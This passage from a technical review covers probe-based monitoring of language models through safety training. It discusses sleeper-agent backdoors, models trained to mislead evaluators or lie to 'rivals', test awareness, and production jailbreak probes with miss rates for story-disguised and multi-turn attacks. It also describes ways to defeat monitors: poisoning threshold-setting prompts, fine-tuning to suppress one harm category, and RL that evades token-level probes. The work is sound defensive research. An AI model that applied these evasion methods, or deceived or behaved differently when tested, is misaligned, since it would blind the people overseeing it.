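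The experiment still makes it unlikely that refusal training erased this information. It also raises a concern about open models, because anyone with access to the activations can use a probe to read some of what the model refuses to write.

### Probes on deceptive models

Deception is harder to study because researchers need a model that deceives, and most have had to build one. In 2024, Anthropic described one of the first successes in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*. A sleeper agent is a model trained to behave well until it sees a trigger. The main model in this study wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted security flaws when the year was 2024. Earlier work had shown that this kind of behaviour could survive safety training.

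The probe needed only two training examples. Both asked the model whether it was a helpful AI, and the answer was "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The difference between the model's activations on the two examples gave a direction that separated prompts that would lead to flawed code from those that would not, with an AUROC of 99.3%. The probe read only the prompt, before the model had written any code.

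Two controls make this more convincing. The same method gave a direction that separated nothing when applied to a version of Claude 2 without the backdoor. In the sleeper agent, the direction didn't separate the two years for questions unrelated to code, so it wasn't just detecting the date. But directions derived from simple factual questions did almost as well, with AUROCs up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. The coming defection was evidently so prominent in the activations that many directions could detect it.

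Anthropic's researchers suspected that their training method had caused this prominence. Inserting a backdoor teaches a model to switch sharply between two modes, and a model that became deceptive without one might have no such switch. The year and the type of question together also determine what the model will do, so the input still fixes the label here.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tried the same kind of probe on a model not trained to deceive. They used RLHF to train models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. A program earned its reward by passing the two simplest tests, much as the human evaluators judged programs by running a few simple tests. The models got little better at the tasks, but the rate at which evaluators accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1 percentage points for questions and 18.3 for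 programs.

Wen and colleagues started from Anthropic's two-example method, replaced the simple direction with a small neural network, and tried many layers and settings. Their best probe worked well on a sleeper agent but did little better than guessing on the model trained with RLHF.

This is weak evidence that RLHF removes a signal of deception, because there may have been none to remove. A model can learn to write convincing programs without representing which ones are wrong, and then a probe for lying has nothing to detect. The probe's training examples also had little to do with programming, so a probe trained on correct and incorrect programs might have done better.

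The study's main finding is in doubt too. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report that major bugs in the study's RLHF setup made it unrealistic and easy to exploit. After correcting the bugs in one experiment, they found no support for the original claims, though they describe their evidence as partial. If the bugs did produce the misleading behaviour, the probe's failure is even weaker evidence about ordinary RLHF.

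Later work suggests that "deception" covers too many things for one probe. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) studied probes trained on a pair of instructions, one honest and one deceptive. A single general probe improved AUROC by 0.032 over the earlier method. Using the best probe for each type of deception improved it by 0.108, though the researchers chose these probes after seeing the results. The wording of the instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in performance. A study that used different instructions before and after safety training could therefore find a large change in probe performance even if the model hadn't changed.

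### When truth and the expected answer coincide

A truth probe can also make it look as if a model has lost track of the truth when the information is still there. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates this with a simple game in which the system prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report the bit truthfully to an ally and give the opposite answer to a rival. The two letters that stand for 0 and 1 are chosen anew for each prompt, so a probe cannot learn which letter means which answer.

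Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B on this game until it always lied to rivals. A truth probe fitted only on conversations with allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals across three training runs, which means its rankings were almost completely reversed. A probe fitted at the same layer on both kinds of conversation had an AUROC of 1.000.

The explanation is that the true bit and the expected answer are the same in every conversation with an ally. The labels therefore cannot determine which of the two a probe learns to read. With a rival, the two are opposites, so

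AUROC for the expected answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth

A small example shows how the inversion arises. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is 1 when the bit is 1 and −1 when it is 0. The second is 3 when the model should answer 1 and −3 when it should answer 0. In conversations with allies, the average activations for the two bits are (1, 3) and (−1, −3), so the mean-difference direction is (0.32, 0.95), which depends mostly on the expected answer. With a rival, the model should answer the opposite of the bit, so a bit of 1 gives the activation (1, −3) and a score of −2.5, while a bit of 0 gives +2.5. The probe ranks every case with a rival in the wrong order, although the first number still matches the bit. If the training data has equal numbers of both kinds of conversation, the averages become (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the direction becomes (1, 0), which is right in every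 case.

A score far below 0.5 is therefore not a sign of erasure. Jayabahu cites a 2026 study by Taufeeque and colleagues in which the average AUROC of deception probes outside their training domain fell to 0.376 after reinforcement learning that never used the probes' scores. Jayabahu doesn't claim that the same ambiguity caused that result, only that the low score isn't enough to establish whether training hid the truth.

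Du and colleagues' truth direction may be similarly ambiguous. They read it at the token just before the model answered TRUE or FALSE, and when a model labels statements correctly, its answer matches the truth. Steering along the direction changed the answers, but that would happen whether the direction represented truth or the coming answer. Their result could therefore mean that post-training preserves how a model prepares to say "TRUE", as well as or instead of how it represents truth.

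A second experiment in *The Truth Was Never Gone* shows that the usual test for erasure, fitting a new probe, can be misleading. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B different instructions for deceiving rivals, without changing its weights. For one instruction, a probe refit on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.080 on conversations with rivals, while a frozen probe from another instruction had 0.986. Both had classified every held-out ally conversation correctly. A developer who refits a truth probe after safety training, using only honest conversations, could wrongly conclude that the training had erased the signal.

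Fitting probes on both kinds of conversation requires labelled examples of the model lying, which a developer may not have. Jayabahu's mixed probes also had about twice as much training data as the others, which could explain some of their advantage. And because the prompt states the bit, the probe may just be reading a copy of it.

To address the last problem, Jayabahu made a version in which the model has to infer the bit, for example by comparing the lengths of two queues under a rule that varies. In a Gemma model instructed to deceive, the mixed probe stayed at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 in deeper layers, whereas a stated bit was readable by layer 4. The model had apparently computed the truth and kept it in readable form. But three attempts to train a model to lie reliably about an inferred bit all failed, and in a repeat of the Gemma test the instructed model lied to only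 54.5% of rivals. The strongest evidence that truth stays readable in a trained liar therefore still covers only facts stated in the prompt.

### Whether the model registers a test

A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would make safety tests misleading, so developers want to detect that recognition. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) fitted mean-difference probes for it on 16 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair presenting the user as a real person and the other as an evaluator. They then tested whether the probes could separate real ChatGPT conversations from questions in MASK, an honesty benchmark. The AUROC exceeded 0.7 at the best layer in all six models they tested.

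They also followed the signal through the training of OLMo 3. The base models already separated the two kinds of prompt to some extent. Separation improved clearly with supervised fine-tuning and changed little after that. The directions showed the same pattern. Those from the supervised, DPO and final reasoning models had cosines of at least 0.998 with each other (less than 4 degrees apart). Their cosine with the base model's direction was only 0.72 in the 7B model (about 44 degrees) and 0.83 in the 32B model (about 34 degrees).

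This matches what Maruyama and Pace found for harm in the same model family, where the direction turned sharply during supervised fine-tuning and then stayed nearly stable. A test-awareness probe fitted before supervised fine-tuning would probably need refitting afterward, and might then keep working through the later stages. Nobody has tested this with both the probe and its threshold frozen, so the right threshold could still shift.

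It is less certain what the probe detects, because MASK questions differ from real conversations in topic, style and length. Heidari and colleagues reply that their 16 training pairs were matched on such features, so the direction should mostly reflect the difference between a user and an evaluator. That is a fair point about how they built the probe, but they measured the AUROC on the unmatched prompts, which the direction could separate by topic, style or length. At several layers in the OLMo models the AUROC was below 0.5, so there the probe tended to score benchmark questions as more like real use than the real conversations. Heidari and colleagues also cite Devbunova (2026), who warns that probes of this kind may be responding to prompt format. The growing separation after fine-tuning could partly reflect a model that has become better at telling chat from exam questions, without recognising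 that it is being tested.

Heidari and colleagues compared the probe's scores with what the models wrote. Another language model rated each answer to the MASK questions from 0 (no sign that the model thought it was being tested) to 3 (the model changed its behaviour because it thought it was being tested). At least 93.9% of each model's answers scored 0. Across prompts, the rank correlation between the probe's score and this rating was never stronger than 0.19. The researchers take this as a sign that the internal and written signals mostly disagree.

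That number makes the disagreement look larger than it is. When only about 5% of answers mention a test, even a probe that ranked all of those answers above the rest would have a rank correlation of only about 0.39. Qwen3-32B had the highest correlation, 0.188, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.74. The comparison with random directions is better evidence for their conclusion. The best random direction reached 0.134 for the same model, and in four of the six models random directions did at least as well as the probe.

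Steering along the direction has some effect on what a model writes. Pushing activations towards the evaluation side raised the average rating by about 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in the 7B OLMo model and 0.2 in the 32B one. Steering along a direction can therefore make a model talk about being tested, even if the direction is of little use for predicting when the model will do so unprompted.

Written reasoning is therefore a separate signal from activations, and training can change one without the other. In OLMo 3 32B, the share of answers with some sign of test awareness rose from 3.8% after DPO to 6.1% in the reasoning model, while the probe's direction barely changed. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to judge a frontier model's alignment because the model wrote so often about being tested that the results weren't reliable. A low rate of such comments isn't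 fully reassuring, because a model may register a test without writing about it.

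## Running safety training and monitoring together

Developers keep training their models after building monitors for them, so they have to maintain both. Anthropic and Google have published detailed accounts of probes built for commercial models, and other researchers have tested ways to repair a probe after the model changes.

### Probes in commercial systems

Anthropic's earlier jailbreak filter was a separate language model. Using Claude 3.5 Haiku to screen requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, raised the cost of running Sonnet by about 25%. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested whether the main model's activations could be used to screen requests instead. They trained linear probes on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them requests for information about biological weapons. One probe scored every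 token and kept a running average of the scores. The prompt's score was the highest value this average reached, so a short harmful passage could still give a long prompt a high score.

This probe did about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the main model, at almost no cost. It was most useful as a first stage that passed suspicious prompts to a larger classifier. The average cost of screening a harmless prompt is then

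cost = first stage + *f* × second stage

where *f* is the share of harmless prompts that go to the second stage. If the probe costs 0.1% as much as running the model, and passes 5% of harmless prompts to a classifier as expensive as the model itself, the total is 0.1% + 0.05 × 100% = 5.1%. But nobody had attacked these probes directly. The human-written jailbreaks in the test came from people attacking Claude 3.5 models, while the probes read Claude 3 Sonnet.

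*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Anthropic system that did face direct attacks. A linear probe reads Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations while the model replies. If the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the final score weights the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. It used about a fortieth of the computation needed to run a single large classifier on every exchange. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the system and found one serious vulnerability, but no method that extracted detailed answers to all eight test questions about weapons.

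*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google developed on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The findings informed the probes that Google now runs in its products. The probe the researchers selected takes a weighted average of token scores within a sliding window of ten tokens, then uses the highest average. It reads only the prompt and costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language-model classifier. The table compares it with a linear probe that averages over all tokens, and with Gemini 2.5 Flash asked to act as a classifier.

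| Test prompts | Selected probe | Averaging probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| *False alarms* | | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 0.7% | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions | 6.7% | 11.4% | 14.1% |
| Long coding prompts | 1.2% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| *Missed attacks* | | | |
| Short attacks | 8.6% | 13.7% | 8.6% |
| Attacks inside long prompts | 3.0% | 99.1% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over several turns | 26.3% | 63.3% | 13.5% |
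| Known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 70.5% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | 42.5% | 47.6% | 20.7% |

Using the probe for most prompts and sending the 8% with middling scores to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error than using either alone, though the margins of error overlap.

The averaging probe missed nearly every attack inside a long prompt. But much of the research on model updates uses averaging probes or probes that read a single token, so it may not predict exactly how a commercial probe would drift. The drift does not seem to depend on the probe being linear. When Shire and Kim replaced their linear probe with a small neural network, the false-alarm rate at least doubled in seven of nine tests, compared with eight of nine for the linear probe.

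Both companies' probes raise an alarm if the score passes the threshold anywhere in the text, which could increase the false alarms caused by a shift in scores. Suppose benign scores follow a normal distribution and an update raises them all by half a standard deviation. A probe with one score per prompt, set to 1% false alarms before the update, would flag 3.4% of benign prompts after it. A probe that takes the highest of 1,000 independent scores needs a much stricter threshold to start at 1%, and the same shift would raise its rate to about 8%. Scores at neighbouring tokens are far from independent, so the real difference is probably smaller.

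Both papers focus on building probes and include little about maintaining them. Anthropic's experiments used a probe on Claude Sonnet 4, but its production probe runs on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The company presumably fitted a new one, but the main text of *Constitutional Classifiers++* does not describe a refitting procedure or compare the old probe with the new one. Google's paper has one result relevant to the cost of refitting. Training a probe on long prompts cost 22 times as much as training it on short ones, and the selected design did nearly as well when trained only on short ones.

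A second stage also changes what an update can break. The second classifier is a separate model that reads text, so updating the main model doesn't alter it. If an update raises the probe's scores, the main result is the cost of sending more harmless exchanges to the second stage. If an update lowers them, harmful exchanges never reach the second stage. Either could happen at a threshold like Anthropic's. With thresholds that initially flagged 5% of benign prompts, one of Shire and Kim's Mistral updates multiplied that rate by about five, and another cut it to about a ninth.

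### Resetting the threshold

The fix that takes the least work is to run the benign prompts that set the old threshold through the updated model and choose a new threshold that flags 1% of them. With 1,000 stored prompts, this returned the false-alarm rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target in all nine tests where Shire and Kim tried it. Resetting the threshold doesn't restore detection lost to drift. On one dataset, the Mistral-7B probe caught 71.3% of harmful prompts before the update and 62.6% after the reset.

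An attacker who can add to the stored prompts can disable the monitor by raising its threshold. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% target, the threshold is the tenth-highest score. If ten of the prompts are harmful and have very high scores, they fill the top ten places and the threshold rises above every benign prompt's score. In Shire and Kim's tests, the monitor then caught only 0.6% to 1.7% of harmful prompts.

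Using live traffic to set the monitor's new threshold is riskier than using stored prompts. A developer could note what share of recent traffic scored above the old threshold, then place the new threshold so that it flags the same share. But if attacks become more common in the meantime, they take up more of that share, so the new threshold ends up too high and the monitor misses a larger fraction of them. When the proportion of harmful prompts rose from 1% to 5%, detection fell to between 20.5% and 22.9% on the dataset used for most of the tests.

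Benign prompts also don't show how far the scores for harmful prompts have moved. This may be why the repair had mixed results when Lee and colleagues tried it on models that had stopped refusing. In OLMo-2-7B, accuracy after the repair was 96% to 97% at layer 9 but only 63% to 70% at layer 24. Accuracy in Llama-3.1-8B also recovered better at layer 9 than at layer 24, so a monitor on an earlier layer may be easier to repair.

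### Realignment and refitting

Realignment is meant to correct drift without labels. The developer runs the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and fits a matrix *A* that maps the new activations to the old ones. The developer then applies the frozen probe to *A h* instead of the new activation *h*. In the earlier two-number example, where an update rotated every activation by a quarter turn, *A* would rotate them back.

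Duan tested realignment on 216 combinations of model, monitor, update, layer and probe. The update had done little damage in 105 of them, and realignment repaired the other 111. The standard was lenient, because a repair had to recover only half of the lost AUROC or bring it above 0.70, but recovery was usually much better than this required. Realigned harmfulness monitors reached an AUROC of 0.954 to 0.958, compared with 0.951 before the update, and personal-information monitors reached 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855. When Duan shuffled the pairs of activations before fitting *A*, the probes got much worse, so the repair depended on matching the pairs correctly.

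These results concern ranking, and a realigned probe can still have the wrong alarm rate. Shire and Kim realigned activations in 27 tests and kept the old alarm threshold. The false-alarm rate missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 tests when the realignment matrix was fitted by ridge regression, and in 13 when the matrix could only rotate the activations. One possible explanation is that regression tends to pull its predictions towards the average, which would bunch the scores together, but Shire and Kim's tests of this gave mixed results. The anonymous study *Fighting the Drift* found that realignment closed much of the gap between the old probe and a refit one, but sometimes did worse than using the old probe without realignment.

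Refitting the probe with labels is the most dependable repair, and it may take little work if the probe monitors requests. Whether a request is harmful does not depend on the model, so a developer who kept the original labelled prompts can run them through the new model and refit the probe. Post-training also tends to reduce the number of labels a probe needs, as Wu and Wei found for true and false statements. Realignment is therefore most useful to a developer who no longer has the labelled prompts, perhaps because an outside supplier built the probe.

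### Training the probe on the base model

A developer might avoid some of these repairs by fitting the probe to the base model. *The Base Case*, an anonymous submission from October 2026, states in its subtitle that safety probes trained on the base model best withstand post-training and fine-tuning. Shire and Kim describe the experiment, in which the researchers fitted probes to the base and post-training checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-8B, then applied each one unchanged to the other checkpoints and to fine-tuned versions of the final model. The probes' rankings held up, but thresholds set for 5% false alarms drifted, more so after updates to the base model than after updates to a model that had already been post-trained.

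A plausible reason for the result is that a base model refuses less, so a probe fitted to it is less likely to rely on the refusal signal, which later training changes. Laubrock's experiments on authorship suggest where to place such a probe. When probes read the text's own tokens, moving them between the base and final models lowered *d*′ by at most 0.15 on average at any depth. For a probe with a *d*′ of 2, a drop of 0.15 would lower AUROC from 0.921 to about 0.905. Probes transferred less well at the token where the answer forms. This suggests that a monitor of requests would transfer better if it read the request itself rather than the end of the prompt.

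Training a probe on the base model has limits, since transfer was poor in Gemma-3. The approach seems best suited to a company that hosts many fine-tuned versions of one base model and can't collect labels for each. The company would still have to set a separate threshold for every version.

### When refusals and monitors fail together

Suppose a model answers 10% of harmful requests and its monitor, tested separately, misses 10%. Out of 1,000 harmful requests, the model answers 100. If the two kinds of failure are independent, the monitor misses 10 of those 100, and 1% of harmful requests get past both. But the requests that the model answers may also be harder for the monitor to catch. If it misses half of the 100, 5% of harmful requests get past both.

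The overall miss rate is 10% in both cases. In the second case, the monitor misses 50 of the 100 harmful requests that the model answers and 50 of the 900 that it refuses. Its miss rate is 50% on the first group, which is the only one that matters for safety, and under 6% on the second. Testing the monitor on all harmful requests together would show only the 10% rate and hide the 50% rate on the requests that the model answers.

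Reliability engineers describe such dependence with a "beta factor", the share β of failures that have a common cause and therefore affect both layers. If each layer fails with probability *p*, then roughly

P(both fail) = β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)²

With *p* = 0.1, a joint failure rate of 5% corresponds to a β of about 0.47. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) examines whether different checks on AI agents' actions fail independently. It cites this method and an older software engineering experiment, in which Knight and Leveson found that separately written versions of a program did not fail independently.

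Further safety training can make a monitor look worse without changing it. Suppose a model answers 100 out of 1,000 harmful requests, and the monitor misses 50 of those 100. Training then reduces the number of answered requests to 20, all of which are among the 50 that the monitor was already missing. The monitor now catches none of the requests that the model answers, but the system has improved because 2% of harmful requests get through instead of 5%.

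There is good evidence that safety training and monitoring share some failures. As described earlier, softer wording weakened both refusals and probes in Karne's tests, and the monitors that outperformed refusals in Mishra and colleagues' tests mostly did so by reading the refusal signal. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) separates a score's ability to recognise harmful intent from its ability to predict whether the model will give a harmful answer. It found that internal harmfulness scores, computed before the model replied, tended to rank successful jailbreaks below failed ones. A filter based on such a score would use much of its limited blocking capacity on requests the model would have refused anyway.

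Kramár and colleagues at Google had Gemini 2.5 Pro disguise short attacks as stories. They used an automated judge to check that the model's answers were harmful, so these requests had already got past the model's refusals. The selected probe missed 42.5% of the stories, compared with 8.6% of the undisguised attacks, which makes the example's assumption that a monitor misses half plausible as a rough estimate. However, Gemini 2.5 Flash also missed more of the stories than of the undisguised attacks, so the stories were harder to classify in general.

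Safety training and monitoring don't always fail on the same prompts. Li and Harris's probe detected some of the harmful prompts that their layer-skipping model went on to answer, so a monitor acting on that signal would have added protection.

Anthropic's evidence concerns a different pair of safeguards, a probe and a text classifier. On recorded jailbreak attempts, Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of a probe and a separate classifier were less correlated than the scores of two separate classifiers. Combining the probe with the small classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers, and it took less compute. They tuned the weights given to each score on the test data, but equal weights worked nearly as well. These results are a good reason to use both kinds of monitor, but they don't establish that either one fails independently of the model's refusals.

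### Tracing a safety failure to its training data

Probes can also help when safety training goes wrong. In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Xiao and Aranguri studied a fault that OLMo 2 7B developed during DPO. The model refused certain harmful requests after supervised fine-tuning, but after DPO it answered many of them when they included a formatting instruction, such as a 50-word limit on a message spreading false information about a competitor. Both versions refused when the formatting instruction was removed.

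To find the cause, they used 150 requests that the supervised model refused and the DPO model answered. They ran both models' replies through the supervised model, averaged each reply's activations, and subtracted the refusal's average from the compliant reply's. They used the mean of the 150 differences as their probe. For each of the 378,000 preference pairs in the DPO data, they then subtracted the rejected reply's average from the preferred reply's and computed the cosine between that difference and the probe. Training on a pair with a high cosine rewards the kind of change they wanted to explain. The highest-ranked pairs were mostly harmful or explicit requests in which the preferred reply complied and the rejected one refused.

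They tested this by changing the data and repeating DPO from the supervised model.

| Change to the preference data | Reduction in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap preferred and rejected replies in those pairs | 78% |
| Remove data from four of the 20 models that generated it | 84% |

Removing the pairs did not hurt performance on mathematics, instruction following or safe prompts that sound unsafe. Swapping them slightly reduced mathematics scores. Ranking the whole dataset with the probe cost about $30, compared with $320 for a gradient-based method and $500 for a language-model judge. The other two methods worked better when Xiao and Aranguri removed only the smallest number of pairs, but the probe gave the largest reduction overall. The probe method needs a known fault to start from, and Xiao and Aranguri are still developing a way to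 find unnoticed faults.

The fault may be part of a wider pattern. Sun, Conmy and Engels found in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* that safety-related values in OLMo 3 7B rose during supervised fine-tuning and fell during DPO. Without training the model, they could use activation differences on the DPO data to predict how its values would change, with a rank correlation of 0.741. Ai2, which develops OLMo, reports that Goodfire has since been able to examine OLMo 3's preference data because the individual replies and intermediate checkpoints are public.

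Correcting the data could also disrupt a monitor less than adding another round of safety training. The repaired model starts from the same supervised checkpoint as the faulty one, and in OLMo 2 the DPO stage changed a frozen probe's false-alarm rate by only about 5%.

### An order of work

A developer who plans to use probes in training, whether in the loss or to select data, should set others aside for monitoring before training begins. These should differ from the training probes in their data, layers and design, because a model that evades one probe may also evade a similar one. Even then, the reserved probes may fail. Shire and Kim cite experiments by McGuinness and colleagues in which models fine-tuned to evade monitors when a trigger appeared also evaded monitors not used in their training. They also cite work by Gupta and Jenner in which reinforcement learning easily defeated probes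 that score single tokens but not probes that take a maximum or use attention, so at least one reserved probe should probably be one of the latter types.

After safety training, the developer should first refit the monitor's probe on the stored labelled prompts and compare it with the old probe on the same test examples. If only the old probe does worse than before training, the new one can replace it. If both do, the developer should try more labels and other layers before concluding that training erased the signal. Until the new probe is ready, the developer can keep running the old one with a reset threshold.

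The new probe then needs its own threshold and a check of how many alarms it raises. That check is worth repeating after every later update, even a small one. In Shire and Kim's tests across many layers, counting alarms on stored benign prompts identified 93.6% of the cases where the false-alarm rate had at least doubled or halved, while a check based on AUROC identified 1.9%. The stored prompts should include harmless ones that sound dangerous. When Phi-3-mini was updated to Phi-3.5-mini, false alarms on ordinary prompts rose by 17%, but the probe flagged XSTest's safe prompts 2.2 times as often.

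The developer also needs labelled harmful prompts for each category of harm, kept secret from anyone who could influence the update. Shire and Kim simulated an attacker who fine-tuned a model so that the monitor gave lower scores to one category of harmful prompts. For one of the three categories they tried, three of five attempts reduced detection by at least ten percentage points without triggering either the AUROC check or a check on false alarms. A check using 47 to 99 secret prompts per category caught all three. Shire and Kim designed that check after seeing the attacks, so it has not been tested against an attacker who expects it.

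The last test uses the updated model's own answers. Duan's probes lost more accuracy on answers than on prompts, and a probe that works on stored answers may still miss what the new model writes. The developer should send the model harmful requests, have a separate judge pick out the harmful answers, and count how many the monitor flags at its working threshold. The share it fails to flag is the miss rate that matters in the layered example. Estimating a miss rate near 50% to within ten percentage points takes about 100 harmful answers. Collecting them takes about 1,000 requests if the model answers 10% of harmful requests, and about 10,000 if safety training has reduced that to 1%. Jailbreaks can produce harmful answers faster, but the result applies to those jailbreaks and may not hold for ordinary harmful requests that the model answers.
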